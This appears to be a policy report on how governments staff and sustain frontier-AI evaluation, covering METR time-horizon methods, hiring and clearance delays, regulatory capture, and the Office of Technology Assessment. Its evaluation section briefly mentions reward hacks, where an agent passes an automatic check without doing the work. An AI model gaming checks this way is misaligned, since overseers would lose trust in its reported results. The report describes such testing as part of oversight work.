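# How governments build and keep the expertise to track frontier AI

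## What a government needs to know about frontier AI, and why it is hard to find out

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that developers build on them. Today these are mainly large language models and the agents that run on them. Agents are programs that plan a task, use software tools and work through many steps with little human help. A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the leading models, and their staff know far more about them than anyone in public service. Governments still have to decide whether the models need rules, whether they endanger national security, and what to do if one turns out to be dangerous.

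The frontier has no fixed boundary. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study by a mostly Chinese writing group, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for model size or the computing power used in training. The boundary also shifts with the tools and permissions that users give a model. A government that wants to track the frontier therefore has to keep working out where it is.

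Tracking frontier AI requires measuring what the models can do, including things their developers don't want them to do, such as helping with a cyberattack. It also requires testing the safeguards that developers add to prevent misuse, such as refusals, filters and monitoring. Another task is estimating how fast the models are improving, because rules take time to write and should fit the models that exist when they come into force. The results have to reach a minister, a regulator or a security agency in time to inform a decision.

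Few countries do all of this well. The World Internet Conference group found that most of the 24 countries it examined were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying what companies do. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The group worked from public information, so it would have missed any secret testing programme, but the pattern is plausible because a government can set up an office much faster than it can staff it with people who know how to test a model.

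### People, access, computing power and secure facilities

A tracker needs four things, and no single organisation holds all of them.

The people who understand frontier models best are mostly those who train them, and they work for AI companies. Governments hire from the same pool. The leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, include people who used to lead teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and annual funding of £66 million.

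Testers need computing power because a serious test can mean running a model thousands of times. The developers own or rent the largest clusters. AISI has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, and few other public testers have comparable access.

Secure facilities are the only thing testers need that states already own, in their intelligence agencies and defence laboratories. Testers need them when a test involves weapons or state secrets, or when a company provides a model that foreign spies would want to steal. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

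Governments also need access, which the companies control. The most basic level is what any paying customer gets. Pre-deployment access, which AISI has for leading models, lets an outside tester use a model before its developer releases it. Access to internal data goes further and covers the company's own test results, its use of computing power and its private risk assessments.

METR's 2026 study of Anthropic shows how important internal data can be. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount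 and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that the company removed most of the evidence the testers had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

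The same project made it possible to compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public risk report of August stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An official with only the public report could not have known how close a judgment this was.

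### One evaluation, step by step

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. One example task, described on the programming blog emptysqua.re, is to make a Python program run faster by moving its calculations onto a graphics chip, which takes a human specialist about eight hours.

Someone has to establish that human figure before testing the model. For most of its tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the work, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. For times of 4 and 16 hours, it is 8 hours (the square root of 4 × 16), while the ordinary average is 10.

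The testers then connect the model to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. They practise on a small set of tasks and fix failures caused by the set-up, since a badly configured model looks weaker than it is. They then start the runs that count towards the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent attempts at each task, scored by an automatic check. For the Python program, the check might test whether the output is correct and the program runs fast enough. Reviewers then look for reward hacks, cases in which the agent satisfies the check without doing the work.

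Suppose that three of the six attempts pass. The success rate is 50%, but with so few attempts the exact 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 88%, so this result alone would barely distinguish a model that usually fails from one that usually succeeds. METR therefore combines about 1,000 runs on more than a hundred tasks into one number, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

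The calculation is a curve fit. Let *t* be the time a task takes a person and *h* the horizon. The fitted probability of success is then

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction t/h is 1 and *p* is one half, whatever the value of β. Setting *p* to 0.8 instead gives the 80% horizon, *h* × 0.25^(1/β). With β equal to 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about two hours.

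It is easy to read too much into a time horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So although the horizon is defined by a 50% success rate, the model's results were consistent on roughly two-thirds of these tasks. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and agents usually finish faster. That person is assumed to be new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and the tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's follow-up work found that agents did substantially worse when testers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check. Time horizons also don't measure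 safeguards or how a model behaves when nobody is checking, so those need other evaluations.

### The pace

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

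Governments work on longer cycles. A ministry might need nine months to fill a technical post, or commission a study that takes two years. During such a delay, task length grows by a factor of 2 raised to the number of doublings, which is the delay divided by the doubling time.

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-month hiring process | 1.3 doublings, 2.4 times longer | 2.5 doublings, 5.7 times longer |
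| Two-year study | 3.4 doublings, 11 times longer | 6.7 doublings, about 100 times longer |

If the horizon starts at one work week, it would grow to nearly six weeks of full-time work during the nine months before the new recruit's first day. After two years, it would exceed a full working year. These figures only extrapolate a trend that could change, but an office that plans its hiring and studies as though the models will stay the same is making a much bolder assumption.

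The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even a small error in the doubling time compounds, so if it is off by 10% in either direction, the hundredfold growth over two years could be anywhere from about 67-fold to about 170-fold.

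Each doubling may not be an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps, so the chart makes some of the early progress look harder than it was.

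Specialists misjudge the pace too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that in January 2026, before she joined METR, she forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. By early March the forecast seemed to her much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already been measured at about 12 hours. That estimate had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, since METR had few tasks long enough to tell strong models apart. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing suite. When METR (2026) released that suite in January, it acknowledged that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and had estimated the others. Anyone tracking AI progress has to keep building harder tests, and people have to attempt each new set of tasks first to establish how long they take.

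The more serious disagreement is about work whose quality is hard to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's results point in a similar direction. Its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Within a year, though, newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on that kind of task. The research group Epoch AI found a clear acceleration across several measures but cautions that hard-to-verify work may not have sped up as much.

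The two kinds of evidence suit different government decisions. The steep curve is a fair guide to cyber risk because it is easy to check whether a break-in to a computer network worked. It is a poor guide to when AI will replace a policy analyst, and a ministry that relied on it for that would probably expect the replacement too soon.

Even good measurements can arrive late. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation and lacks the capacity to cover every model. AISI published the first overview of its testing in December 2025, drawing on two years of work. Its day-to-day contact with companies and national security officials let it share findings faster with the people who could act on them.

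### Older arrangements and newer ones

Long before AI, governments had to judge technologies that others understood better, and they have done so in several ways. Technology assessment offices employ analysts who study a technology's likely effects and the policy options, and who write for lawmakers or ministers. The US Office of Technology Assessment did this for Congress until 1995. Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a company's own staff or a private body judge compliance on its behalf, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with Boeing. National laboratories are large, permanent, government-funded research institutions whose scientists can do secret work with their own equipment. In the United States, contractors usually manage them.

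Since 2023 governments have also founded institutes to test AI. The leading examples are Britain's AISI and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI. The European Union's AI Office has similar technical needs and also has legal powers over developers.

### Retention, independence and influence

Three questions apply to all of these bodies: whether they keep their experts, whether they can report what they find, and whether anybody acts on it.

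Retention is how well an organisation keeps its skilled staff and their knowledge over the years. It is rarely easy for a ministry, because companies can usually offer higher pay. Headcount is weak evidence of retention, because a technical staff of a hundred could be the same people for five years or a new group every year. Better evidence would be the yearly rate of departures, typical length of service, where leavers go, and whether anyone who built last year's tests is still there to build the next ones. Some knowledge can remain after the person who developed it leaves. For example, AISI publishes Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and a successor can learn to use it, but nobody can pick up a colleague's feel for when a model is gaming a test in the same way.

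Independence is the freedom to reach and report findings that the companies under study, or the government in power, would dislike. A body can be independent of one and not the other. Independence from industry depends on who pays, who can redact or delay a report, and who can withdraw access. The strongest evidence of it would be a tester publishing a finding that a company disliked and keeping its access afterwards. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, apart from free use of the company's models, and it published a less comfortable reading of the speed-up than Anthropic had. But it let Anthropic decide which evidence the public could see. A body that takes no industry money can still be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry's interests or share its outlook.

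An office's independence from politicians can be judged by who appoints and dismisses its head, who sets its budget, and whether staff can publish without a minister's approval. It would be good evidence of independence if an office published a report that embarrassed the government and still had its director and funding a year later. AISI sits inside a ministry and has the backing of the prime minister's office, so its findings can reach people in power quickly. That position also lets ministers delay or soften the findings, whether or not any minister has done so.

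Influence is the degree to which findings change a law, a rule, a budget or a company's release decision. Briefings and citations are easy to count but are weak evidence of it. A convincing case needs a dated finding, a later decision based on it, and some reason to think the decision would otherwise have been different. The UK factsheet credits AISI's testing with helping companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but gives no example of a release that a company delayed or changed as a result. Such cases may exist, but testers often get their information under confidentiality agreements, and a company that quietly fixes a flaw before launch has little reason to announce it. This makes influence the hardest of the three to judge from outside.

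## Why experts leave and how agencies are captured

Retention and independence are connected, because the companies that can hire an official away are often the ones that official oversees. Pay is the usual explanation for why experts leave, but it doesn't explain why anyone becomes an expert in government, or why some stay when they could earn more elsewhere. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models both choices mathematically. The model covers the civil service in general, and most of it applies to AI.

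### The slackers and zealots model

The model has two players, a legislature and an official, and runs for two periods. In each period the official picks a policy. The outcome is that policy plus a random shock, which stands for everything an uninformed person can't foresee. The legislature wants the outcome to be zero. It also sets the official's discretion, meaning how far from zero the policy may go.

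Officials are either zealots, who care about the outcome and prefer a different one than the legislature does, or slackers, who care only about their own material rewards. The legislature can't tell which type an official is. Either type can become an expert at a personal cost, *c*, which means learning the size of the shock before choosing the policy. After the first period, the official can leave for an outside job that pays *w*, which is more than the government's wage, *r*. An official who wants to stay keeps the job with probability ρ, the model's measure of job security.

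In the model, slackers always leave government because outside jobs pay more. They never put in the effort to become experts, because that expertise is worth little outside government and wouldn't raise their pay there.

Zealots gain something else. An expert can steer outcomes better, and the legislature, which also benefits from informed decisions, gives more discretion to an official it knows to be an expert. Let *A* be the value to a zealot of making informed decisions with a newcomer's discretion. Let *B* be the value of making them with the wider discretion that an expert earns. Both are gains over making uninformed decisions as a newcomer. The zealot becomes an expert if

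(1 − ρ)*A* + ρ(*B* − (*w* − *r*)) > *c*

Gailmard and Patty assume that *A* is smaller than *c*, so expertise isn't worth acquiring for a single period. With no job security, ρ is 0, the left side falls to *A*, and nobody invests. If, to use made-up values, *A* is 3, *B* is 9, *c* is 4 and the pay gap, *w* − *r*, is 2, the left side becomes 3 + 4ρ, so zealots invest once their chance of keeping the job exceeds 25%. If the pay gap widens to 5, the left side is only 3 + ρ, and even a guaranteed job isn't enough. Cutting *B* from 9 to 6 instead, by giving experts less say, has the same effect.

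Two stable outcomes follow. In one, which Gailmard and Patty call a "regime of clerkship", the legislature grants no discretion, no official puts in the effort to become an expert, and everybody leaves. In the other, "politicized competence", the zealots become experts and stay. Neither outcome produces neutral experts who carry out the legislature's wishes, because the neutral officials are the slackers, and no available incentive would make them learn. Simply paying more than the private sector wouldn't help, since it would also keep the slackers, who still wouldn't invest in expertise.

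The legislature accepts some drift towards the zealots' views in exchange for informed decisions, unless those views are too far from its own. Expertise also collapses when nearly all recruits are zealots, because each can leave the hard work of learning to a successor.

### Does the model fit an AI testing team?

A machine-learning engineer who takes a large pay cut to test AI models for the government probably has strong opinions about AI, whether about catastrophic risk or national advantage. The theory predicts that testing teams will be full of such people. It also implies that replacing them with people who have no opinions would produce a team whose members neither build expertise nor stay. Strong views needn't bias the results, and evaluations have some protection against bias that policy memos lack, because another team can rerun them.

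Most testing bodies don't make policy, so their nearest equivalents to discretion are choosing what to test, being free to publish, and seeing someone act on the findings. If no one reads their reports, *B* is hardly larger than *A*, and the model predicts clerkship.

Staff judge their job security partly by what happens to others. The removal of CAISI's director gave everyone there a reason to lower their estimate of ρ. Schedule F, the plan to make many mid- and high-level US civil servants dismissible at will, is designed to lower ρ. The Democracy Reform Primer Series' *Implementing Schedule F* summarises research that associates merit-based civil services with better performance and less corruption. Political pressure also changes who remains. Using a related model, *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) found that when a president imposes policies from the centre, moderate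 officials are the most likely to quit, while more extreme ones may wait for an ally to win the White House. A government that pressures its experts because they seem too political could therefore end up with a more political staff.

Gailmard and Patty's assumption that expertise has little value outside government is the one that fits AI worst. Their results still hold if expertise is only partly specific to government, but not if it raises outside pay so much that even slackers, who have no interest in policy, want it. That may well be the case in AI. Someone who learns to build evaluations at public expense can sell the skill to any developer, so even slackers have a reason to join, learn and leave. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) concluded that agencies whose expertise sells in the private sector need quite different pay and promotion rules from those whose expertise doesn't.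 A testing institute has both kinds of expertise. Skill in red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, transfers to the private sector. Long careers matter most for knowledge that doesn't transfer, such as how to combine test results with classified intelligence and which official can act on them.

### Pay, hiring and clearance

In the US, median pay for software engineers at AI companies is over $500,000, while the General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal staff, had a 2025 ceiling of $195,200, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute. Agencies can add a 25% bonus, which would raise pay at the ceiling to $244,000. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) can approve a 50% bonus, but total pay is normally capped at $250,600, so the larger bonus adds little for someone at the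 ceiling. OPM can exceed that cap for positions it designates as critical. Britain's AISI pays its technical staff more than normal civil-service rates.

Hiring is slow as well. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* examined how quickly the US government could bring in outside AI experts and identified three hiring routes as the most useful.

| Route | Who can come | Usual time | Who pays | Main limit |
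|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | 3 to 6 months, sometimes a year | Negotiable; the home institution can pay everything | Excludes company staff; two years, extendable once by up to two more |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | Potentially fast, but internal reviews can slow it | Government, up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, or nobody | Can't do the work of regular staff |
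| Schedule A | Usually anyone | Weeks or months | Government, on the normal scale | Some appointments last only 30 to 60 days |

Security clearance adds to the wait. A Secret clearance takes several months. *Building AI Surge Capacity* reports that a Top Secret clearance with access to the most tightly held intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Non-citizens, who make up a large share of AI researchers in the United States, can't get a clearance. Agencies differ in how much past drug use they accept, and some accept almost none.

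These delays matter most for short appointments. The US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025, hires early-career technologists for two years at $150,000 to $200,000, as MeriTalk reported. A recruit who needs the highest clearance and waits a year for it spends half the term without access to classified work.

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, wanted Tech Force's first cohort of about 1,000 in place by the end of March 2026, according to Fortune (2025). By May agencies had hired roughly 200 people, of whom 10 had started work. About 500 had started by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The Energy Department's chief information officer pointed to lengthy onboarding as a reason for the delay. In a LinkedIn post, the official who runs the government's programme for approving cloud services blamed the legal preference for veterans,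 and was temporarily put on administrative leave as a result.

Still, 500 is a lot by past standards. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. But the 500 recruits are spread across agencies, and most will probably work on those agencies' own systems, so few are likely to test frontier models. Retention is the other weakness, though a House bill would let fellows move more easily into permanent posts (Newhouse 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

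In an emergency, such as the theft of a powerful model, the government might need dozens of specialists within days, and fellows and permanent staff would not be enough. *Building AI Surge Capacity* proposes a National AI Reserve Corps of outside experts who get their clearances in advance, train together, perhaps twice a year, and keep their normal jobs until called up. They would serve as Special Government Employees, who can work up to 130 days a year under somewhat lighter conflict-of-interest rules. Mahmood proposes a similar reserve, starting at the Pentagon with $100 million.

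A reserve deals well with the clearance problem and avoids paying hundreds of specialists to wait. But a crisis also makes these specialists more valuable to their employers, who may not want to release them. A reservist could also be put in charge of diagnosing a failure in their own employer's model, and the company would benefit from being part of the response, if only by limiting the damage to its reputation.

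### The prospect of a later job

An official can favour a company without a bribe or promise. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a "revolving door" between a regulator and its industry can work through norms alone. Officials see which of their predecessors got good jobs and behave accordingly. Whistleblower protection and close scrutiny can deter bribery, but with a revolving door there may be no agreement to expose.

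The best evidence comes from patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over one million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Law firms file applications on behalf of inventors, and the examiner sees the firm's name on the correspondence. The patent office assigns applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners can't pick easy cases from a favoured firm.

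Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The comparison allows for some examiners being more generous than others and some firms filing better applications. This could mean that examiners came to admire certain firms and then joined them. So Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that had not hired the examiner but had offices in the same ZIP code as the one that did, since an examiner who wanted to live there might have hoped for a job at any of them. Grants to those firms were 6.2% to 11% higher. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old universities, while those who stayed at the patent office were not. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring.

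Patents that examiners granted to their future employers were also of lower quality, receiving 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't claim that anyone made a deal, and tacit understandings would produce the same pattern.

Frontier AI has far fewer employers than patent law does. Almost every company an AI tester studies is a possible next employer, so moving the tester to a different company's model doesn't remove the incentive to be lenient. But a testing team can keep its code and logs for others to inspect, whereas a patent examiner makes a discretionary decision that a busy supervisor barely checks. Testers probably have more room to be lenient in choosing which tests to run, and how hard to push the model, than in reporting the score.

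Two studies of banking cast doubt on the idea that regulators are lenient in order to get hired by the firms they oversee. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) compared federal and state supervisors using a rule that rotates them through the same US banks. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often, but the researchers found no support for the revolving door as the reason state supervisors were more lenient. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) traced regulators' careers through their CVs and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, which would be surprising if leniency were the way to get hired. The researchers suggest that regulators may instead gain from complex rules, which make their knowledge more valuable to banks.

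The revolving door may also have benefits. Shive and Forster (2017) found that measures of risk at financial firms fell after the firms hired a former regulator. Law firms that defend companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, tend to hire its tougher lawyers, according to research that Tabakovic and Wollmann cite. A literature review on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) concludes that whether the revolving door looks harmful depends on the agency. Like the patent office, an AI institute has young staff and a large pay gap, so the patent results are a reasonable warning. But AI companies might also want to hire the testers who find the worst flaws in their models.

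### Dependence on information, and a shared outlook

An agency can be captured even if industry doesn't offer its staff jobs. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest American banks, has stationed examiners inside them. After the 2008 financial crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervision had failed. His 2009 report drew on interviews with about two dozen staff. Many described excessive deference to the banks and a culture in which people were afraid to speak up. Some believed that examiners would learn more by staying on good terms with a bank than by confronting it. The report relies on insiders' testimony and doesn't compare them with examiners who worked elsewhere, but the staff had little reason to make themselves look weak.

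The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, in 2011 and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations at Goldman and the Fed, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014. Segarra had concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and on the recordings a superior presses her to soften that conclusion. The New York Fed fired her after about seven months but denied that her finding was the reason. A judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, without a trial.

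Beim's report and Segarra's recordings describe two separate pressures on bank examiners. An examiner who relies on a bank's cooperation for information has reason to avoid annoying it. An examiner who spends every day with the bank's staff can also start to find their explanations reasonable, even with no plans to work there. METR's staff inside Anthropic could face both pressures.

Officials with no one stationed in a company also depend on it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from the companies that have it, which the paper treats as a route to capture in AI. The obvious defence is in-house testing skill, which lets officials check what a company reports. It doesn't help with evidence the company withholds, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report.

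### Lobbying and the choice of agenda

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies might capture US policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers take seriously. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, the category closest to ordinary lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information. Cultural influence through status and influence over the media each came up in seven interviews. The prospect of a later job is not among these six leading channels, even though it has the best statistical evidence from other fields. The interviews can show what informed people worry about, but not how often capture happens.

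In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news coverage of major international AI events. News reports are much better evidence of public lobbying than of quiet influence inside an agency, so this study and the patent study hardly overlap.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) disputes the usual focus on AI companies. It argues that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and that many other groups have reasons to sway a central AI regulator because AI could hurt them. These include schools and universities, healthcare, finance, lawyers and the media. This is a fair point about a regulator with power over how people use AI, but it applies much less to a laboratory that measures whether a model can help build a weapon, because a law firm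 has little to gain from changing that result.

### What can be done about it

A ban on hiring from industry would be the simplest rule, but it would exclude most of the people with the expertise, including some of AISI's leaders. This is a strong objection to restricting who can join an agency, but it applies much less to restricting what officials do after they leave. The patent study found favouritism towards future employers, not past ones.

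Cooling-off periods bar officials from certain jobs for a time after they leave. In Gailmard and Patty's model, such a rule makes staying more attractive by lowering the outside wage. But the model starts with an official who already has the job, so it leaves out any effect on recruitment. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that a ban could put talented people off joining, and that the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder. They can't weigh these effects against the bias with their data. The rule is also hard to design for AI. A ban on joining the company whose model someone tested leaves its rivals as prospective employers, while a ban covering every frontier developer closes most of the market for that person's skills.

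Recusal keeps an official away from matters that involve a personal interest. It works for known conflicts, such as a former employer or a spouse's job, and causes little disruption in a large agency. But in a small testing team that studies only a few companies, one recusal can take a specialist off much of the work. Recusal also can't address the conflict created by a job the official only hopes to get.

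Divestment, the sale of shares that create a conflict, removes a direct financial stake in the result but does nothing about later jobs. It is also expensive for people paid largely in company stock. *Building AI Surge Capacity* finds it especially unappealing for short stints and suggests information barriers or case-by-case waivers as a supplement. Personal conflict-of-interest rules generally don't cover the staff of outside contractors, so an agency can avoid the rules by hiring contractors, but it then loses the protection they provide.

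Fixed terms limit how long staff have to grow comfortable with a company. But they also mean that everyone will soon be looking for work, like the examiners in the patent study, who typically left after a few years. In the model, a term that can't be renewed sets ρ to zero. Rotating permanent staff between companies would break up close relationships while keeping the staff. Rotation can also expose leniency, as it did when federal and state supervisors took turns with the same banks. An AI institute could copy that by having two teams separately test the same model, which would take roughly twice as much staff time.

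## Technology assessment offices: the US Office of Technology Assessment and its successors

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress from 1974 to 1995, regulated nobody, so companies had less reason to pressure its staff than they have to pressure bank and patent examiners. The danger to OTA came from politicians, who chose its subjects, set its budget and eventually closed it.

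Congress created OTA because it didn't trust the White House. In the late 1960s its members had to vote on antimissile systems, supersonic aircraft and the space programme, and much of the expert testimony came from the agencies that wanted the money. During the 1972 debate Charles Mosher, a Republican, complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. The Technology Assessment Act, passed that year, gave OTA the job of telling Congress early about a technology's likely benefits and harms.

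### How OTA worked

A board of twelve members of Congress governed OTA, with three Democrats and three Republicans from each chamber. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with every new Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss him sooner. The director sat on the board without a vote.

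A committee chair or the board could request a full study, or the director could propose one after consulting the board. According to *Science and Congress* in The New Atlantis, OTA also wanted the committee's senior minority member to agree, so that neither party could use a study against the other. In practice, OTA staff often suggested a subject to committee aides, who then requested the study. The board had to approve each study, but its meetings averaged less than an hour because the staff had usually settled any disagreements beforehand.

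A small team then ran the project, typically a full-time director, a senior analyst and a research assistant. It recruited an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people from science, industry, labour and consumer groups, who usually met three times to criticise the work. Outside contractors wrote large parts of many reports, and as many as 75 to 100 outsiders might review a draft. The director and the board approved the final version. According to Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a project usually took one to two years and cost $500,000 on average, and its report ran to 200 to 300 pages.

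The reports gave Congress policy options with the arguments for and against each, but OTA refused to say which was best. This frustrated some members. One leading congressman told the New York Times that Congress needed clear strategic advice instead.

OTA was small. Its first budget, for 1974, was $2 million, and its last full one, for 1995, was $21.3 million ($33.4 million in 2019 dollars). Congress capped its staff at 143 from 1985. Official staff counts peaked at 210 in 1993, probably because OTA had begun counting contractors. Most of the people who contributed to its work were outside experts, perhaps 2,000 a year.

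Nobody seems to have published turnover figures for OTA, so the evidence on retention is anecdotal. A former staff member told The New Atlantis that recruits with a purely scientific background often quit within months because they disliked the messiness of policy. Those who stayed tended to be trained in more than one field, and many became recognised authorities. The physicist John Gibbons directed OTA from 1979 until 1993, when he became President Clinton's science adviser.

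OTA had to fight for control of its own staff. In its early years some board members placed their aides in the office. In 1977 its first director, Emilio Daddario, resigned abruptly amid reports that Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's chairman, wanted to install one of his own people. Both men denied it, but a Republican board member quit in protest, and a prominent Democrat accused Kennedy of using the board for personal political purposes. The next director, Russell Peterson, took the power to hire and fire away from board members. When a senator threatened to halve OTA's budget over this, Peterson replied that he would rather have half the budget with a credible organisation. He won, but he left within a year and a half, after Senator Orrin Hatch objected to a list of research priorities that included population growth and contraception. His successor, Gibbons, returned to working mainly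 on committee requests.

The best evidence of OTA's influence is its 1983 study of lie detectors. OTA reviewed the published research and found no scientific support for using polygraphs to screen employees for security purposes. In criminal investigations, the tests did better than chance but made many errors. Congress put strict limits on employers' use of polygraphs in 1988, and The New Atlantis credits OTA's findings with a large part in that decision. OTA's 1994 study of a plan to replace the Social Security Administration's computers gave Congress options that saved several hundred million dollars.

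The 1972 Act barred OTA from operating laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities, so it couldn't run its own tests and had to rely on other people's evidence when assessing technologies such as lie detectors.

### The missile defence reports

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research that could one day remove the threat of nuclear missiles. The Pentagon programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was soon nicknamed "Star Wars". OTA published three reports on SDI, which made the office more enemies than any of its other work.

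The first was a background paper, a type of document that skipped most of OTA's usual process. Ashton Carter, a physicist who had worked at OTA and who became Secretary of Defense three decades later, wrote it under contract, without an advisory panel. It cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the director could spend without the board's approval.

*Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) examined weapons such as lasers and particle beams that would destroy missiles soon after launch, while their engines were still burning. An attacker could shorten this already brief phase. The engines of the American MX missile burned for about three minutes, but studies for the Defense Department showed that a missile of similar size could finish its burn in under a minute if it carried a quarter less payload. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to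 base national policy on.

The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors". Several senators also suspected that it revealed secrets, including some about an X-ray laser under study at the Livermore national laboratory. Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's critique to three outside reviewers, who advised him not to withdraw it. Warner, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. Warner is a hostile source, but OTA's own advisory council had also told Gibbons that it was dissatisfied with the study. The critics had a good case on procedure, since OTA had published one contractor's analysis of a highly divisive technical question under its own name, and newspapers and politicians treated it as OTA's official verdict.

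OTA's second report, in 1985, went through the full process. OTA said in the report that it was trying to clarify the debate, not resolve it. Supporters of SDI still found little encouragement in the report.

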